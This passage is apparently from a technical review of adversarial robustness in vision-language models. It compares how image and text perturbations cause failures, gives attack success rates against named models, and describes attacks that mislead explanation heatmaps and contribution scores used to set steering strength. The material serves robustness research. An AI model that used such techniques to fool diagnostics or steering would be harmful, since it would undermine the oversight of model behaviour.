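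An attacker can exploit a modality even when it contributes little. On Food101, which pairs food photos with text, a joint classifier was 82.2 per cent accurate. Its accuracy was 78.3 per cent without the photo and 5.0 per cent without the text, so it relied almost entirely on the text. Attacking the photo still lowered accuracy to 72.8 per cent, a drop more than twice as large as the one from removing the photo.

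All of these models are small classifiers, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

### What carries over to language models

In a vision-language model, image and text mix at every layer, so neither has a margin of its own. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that transformers fall outside their main assumption. For models that mix modalities earlier, they give a broader bound that allows for a change in one input moving the other modality's margin too. In the worked example, suppose a change to the second input could also shift the first margin by up to 2 per unit. The lead could then fall by 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 5.5 per unit instead of 1.5, and the second modality's safe distance would drop from 4 to 1.09.

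The general form of the bound still holds for any model. The safe distance for an image is at least the answer's lead divided by the fastest rate at which changing the pixels can reduce that lead. The lead is easy to read from the output, but Yang and colleagues describe computing the rate as demanding even for their classifiers. The formula also doesn't suit text, because no series of tiny steps leads from the word "red" to "blue". For this reason, Yang and colleagues attacked only the photos on Food101.

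Two inputs with the same dominant modality can differ in vulnerability because of the lead alone. For the umbrella input, "red" leads "blue" by 4.55 logits when the model has only the photo, and by 0.54 when it also has the contradictory caption. The photo supplies the evidence for "red" in both cases. If the model is also equally sensitive to the pixels in both, adding the caption reduces the photo's safe distance by 88 per cent.

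A relative limit on the size of a change avoids part of the problem with units. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, allow each modality's features to change by a fixed fraction of their own length. They score a modality's vulnerability as

length of the gradient × length of the features

where the gradient is that of the model's error on the correct answer. Storing the features as smaller numbers makes one factor smaller and the other larger, so the score stays the same. In a small fusion model, attacks became stronger when more of the permitted change went to the modalities with higher scores.

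This is the closest existing link between a gradient score and multimodal vulnerability, but the two agree partly because of how the score is defined. For small changes, the product estimates how much an attack will increase the error, so it should predict the attack's effect whether or not it measures contribution. The attacks also changed features inside the model, which an outsider who can only edit a photo can't alter directly.

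### Testing modality sensitivity

Evidence from current vision-language models comes mostly from changing the image, the text or both and comparing how much the output worsens. Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) did this in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, using four open models asked to draw boxes around named objects. They used 100 images for each of four types of scene and kept those on which a model's boxes overlapped well with the correct ones before any changes were made.

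For each image, an automated search looked for changes that made the model fail while keeping the input fairly close to the original. Image changes included blur, noise and fog, and prompt changes included misspellings, synonyms and irrelevant text. The search ran on the image alone, on the prompt alone and on both together, with a shared limit on total change when both were altered.

The table gives failure rates in per cent for pictures of a single object. A failure is a badly placed box, an empty answer or output in an unreadable format.

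| Model | Images kept | Image changed | Prompt changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95 | 6 | 94 | 93 |
| Nemotron3 Nano Omni-30B | 96 | 21 | 100 | 84 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 32 | 78 | 91 | 97 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 52 | 85 | 92 | 92 |

The task needs both modalities, as the synergistic input C does, so removing either modality would make that modality look essential for every model. Yet changing the image makes 6 per cent of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers fail, compared with 78 per cent of InternVL3.5-8B's. The two models were tested on different subsets of images, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

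Most of Kimi's failures are in formatting. Without unreadable output, its failure rates drop to 12 per cent for image changes, 15 per cent for prompt changes and 8 per cent for both. For Qwen, badly placed boxes alone account for 4 per cent under image changes, 43 per cent under prompt changes and 53 per cent under both. Many of Qwen's other failures under prompt changes are empty answers, which might mean that the model could no longer identify the target from the prompt.

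Weissl and colleagues also measure severity, which they calculate by multiplying the relative loss of box accuracy by one minus the average size of the changes. A severity near 1 means that small changes caused a large loss of accuracy. On single objects, Qwen's severity was 0.26 for image changes, 0.60 for prompt changes and 0.81 for both. On pictures with several objects of one kind, InternVL's severity was 0.76 for image changes and 0.58 for prompt changes, even though the prompt changes caused slightly more failures. Which modality looks more vulnerable can therefore depend on whether the test only counts failures or also accounts for the size of the changes.

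Paired statistical tests support fewer conclusions than the raw rates do. Changing only the image was never significantly more effective than either alternative, and for Kimi and InternVL no option was significantly better than the others. The clearest benefit of changing both modalities was that the prompt needed smaller edits in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and scene. A test that changes one modality at a time can miss this benefit.

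Some of the altered inputs may have been too unclear for anyone to answer. In a study with 2,976 human judgements, people found 60 to 76 per cent of the sampled inputs clear enough to attempt, depending on which model they came from. They rejected 21.6 per cent of Qwen's inputs because of the prompt and 11.5 per cent because of the image, so some of Qwen's apparent vulnerability to text changes reflects damaged instructions. People still placed boxes much more accurately than the models did. Weissl and colleagues caution that their results don't establish how much a model relies on each modality internally, and that a given amount of change to an image isn't equivalent to the same amount of change to text.

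Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, made the modalities more comparable by starting with video, sound and text about the same thing, such as a barking dog. People recognised it from each modality in 93 to 95 per cent of cases. The researchers then replaced one modality with material about something else. Across ten models, accuracy fell by an average of 19.5 points when they replaced the text, 6.1 points when they replaced the video, and hardly at all when they replaced the sound.

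These losses can't test whether reliance predicts vulnerability, because Al Nazi and colleagues use them to define reliance. Replacing a whole modality is also a much larger intervention than a typical adversarial change. But the experiment shows that contradiction doesn't always lower a model's confidence much. Mean confidence stayed between about 60 and 100 per cent even when the researchers replaced all three modalities, so the model's top answer may still have a wide lead when its inputs conflict.

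Attacks that make small changes to images still work against recent models. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 photos so that models would describe content chosen in advance. They changed each pixel value by at most about 6 per cent of its range. The attack succeeded in 67 per cent of cases on GPT-4.1, 63 per cent on Qwen3-VL-235B, 43 per cent on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 12 per cent on GPT-5.6 Luna.

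When a model describes a photo, nearly all the specific content has to come from the image, so the image's contribution should be high for all these models. Yet attack success rates differ more than fivefold between them. Part of this variation may arise because Kwak and colleagues prepared the images without access to the models under attack. A low rate could therefore mean that the changes transferred poorly rather than that the model is robust.

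### From models to single inputs

No published study appears to have tested whether a per-sample contribution score predicts the size of the smallest change to that input that would alter a vision-language model's answer. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods for evaluating multimodal robustness as fragmented, which makes it harder to answer the question by combining results from separate experiments.

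Kwak and colleagues studied a similar question, but only within images. They slightly altered different regions of a photo and measured how much each alteration helped the attack. Regions that received more attention from Qwen3-VL-8B tended to have a larger effect, and the same was true of other models. Attention can therefore help identify sensitive parts of an image, but this doesn't show whether the image is more vulnerable than the text.

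*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* gives a second partial answer by comparing a per-sample score with failures across nine models. It uses Shapley values to measure how far image and question tokens move the output toward the answer the model would give from text alone. The score is high when the question moves the output toward that answer and the image does little to oppose it. On a benchmark of questions that encourage models to ignore the image, accuracy fell from 96 per cent in the tenth of inputs with the lowest scores to 15 per cent in the tenth with the highest. The score detected errors caused by assumptions drawn from the text with an AUROC of 0.835.

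These are ordinary errors, and the score may detect them partly because of how it is defined. Shapley values add up to the total effect, which here is how much closer the complete input brings the output to the text-only answer. If that answer is wrong, as "yellow" is for a banana of another colour, being close to it is almost the same as being wrong. An attacker who wanted the model to say "yellow" would probably find high-scoring inputs easier to attack, because their outputs are already near that answer. The score would be much less informative about an attack aimed at "green".

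This suggests that a useful predictor must refer to a particular alternative answer. Close to the original image, the smallest change that produces that alternative is roughly

lead over the alternative / length of the lead's gradient

If the lead is 2 and the gradient has length 4, the estimate is 0.5. A contribution score would be useful only if it improved on this estimate, just as in steering it would have to improve on the unsteered margin. Removal and Shapley scores might help with larger changes, where a local gradient becomes unreliable. But equal Shapley shares can't distinguish the redundant input B from the synergistic input C.

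Vulnerability is also difficult to measure. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the smallest change that would work, because a better attack might need less. A failed attack doesn't show that an input is safe. If the attack works better on photographs than on scanned pages, a contribution score could seem to predict vulnerability when it only distinguishes between the two kinds of image.

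### Misleading the measure

An attacker might also change a diagnostic's output without changing the model's answer. Babadi and Karimipour (2026) tested this on CLIP models in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*. The explanations they attacked were heatmaps showing how closely each part of an image matches a piece of text. Small changes to an image could shift the highlighted area from an object to the background while the model still recognised the object.

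Babadi and Karimipour measured the shift by comparing the highest-rated patches before and after the change. They divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. Average overlaps ranged from 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k. If the two sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.45 means they share about 62 per cent of their patches. The heatmaps were vulnerable, but these averages don't support the conclusion that an attacker can manipulate them arbitrarily, which Babadi and Karimipour drew.

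Their evidence that predictions stayed the same is also uneven. They report that no class probability changed by more than 0.004 in these tests, but a change that small does not show that the prediction held. In a separate comparison, ordinary attacks changed the predicted class while moving each probability by at most 0.0061, and in some cases by at most 0.0014. Two other cases in that comparison are more convincing, because the predicted class did stay the same, with overlaps of 0.23 and 0.50.

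The experiments concern locations within an image, and nobody seems to have tried the same thing on the shares of image and text. The following analysis, which is original, uses the removal formulas to work out which values an attacker could change. Suppose the attacker can change only the image and must keep the answer's probability with both inputs, *v*(both), the same. The image's leave-one-out value is *v*(both) − *v*(text). The attacker can't change this value, because *v*(both) is held fixed and *v*(text) doesn't depend on the image.

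The Shapley value offers less protection because it also includes *v*(image). In the umbrella example, suppose an altered photo lowered the probability of "red" from 0.95 to 0.20 when the model was given only the photo, but left it at 0.60 when the caption was included. The photo's Shapley value would fall from 0.695 to 0.32, and the caption's would rise from −0.245 to 0.13, so the caption would appear to support the answer it contradicts. Such a photo might be hard to make, since both runs use the same pixels, but the measure doesn't rule it out.

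Gradient and attention measures have no comparable safeguard. Two photos can produce the same answer with the same probability even if the output is much more sensitive to one of them, so an altered photo could change the MCR without changing the answer. Comparing the MCR with the image's leave-one-out value might reveal this, although the two can also disagree on ordinary inputs.

This matters for systems that use contribution to choose a steering strength. AMPS infers the strength from the activation an incoming request produces, so an altered image could in principle make it steer too weakly or too strongly. *SteeringFrames* (Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari, 2026) also shows that images can be trained to reproduce the effect of a steering vector, so an image can do some of the steering itself.
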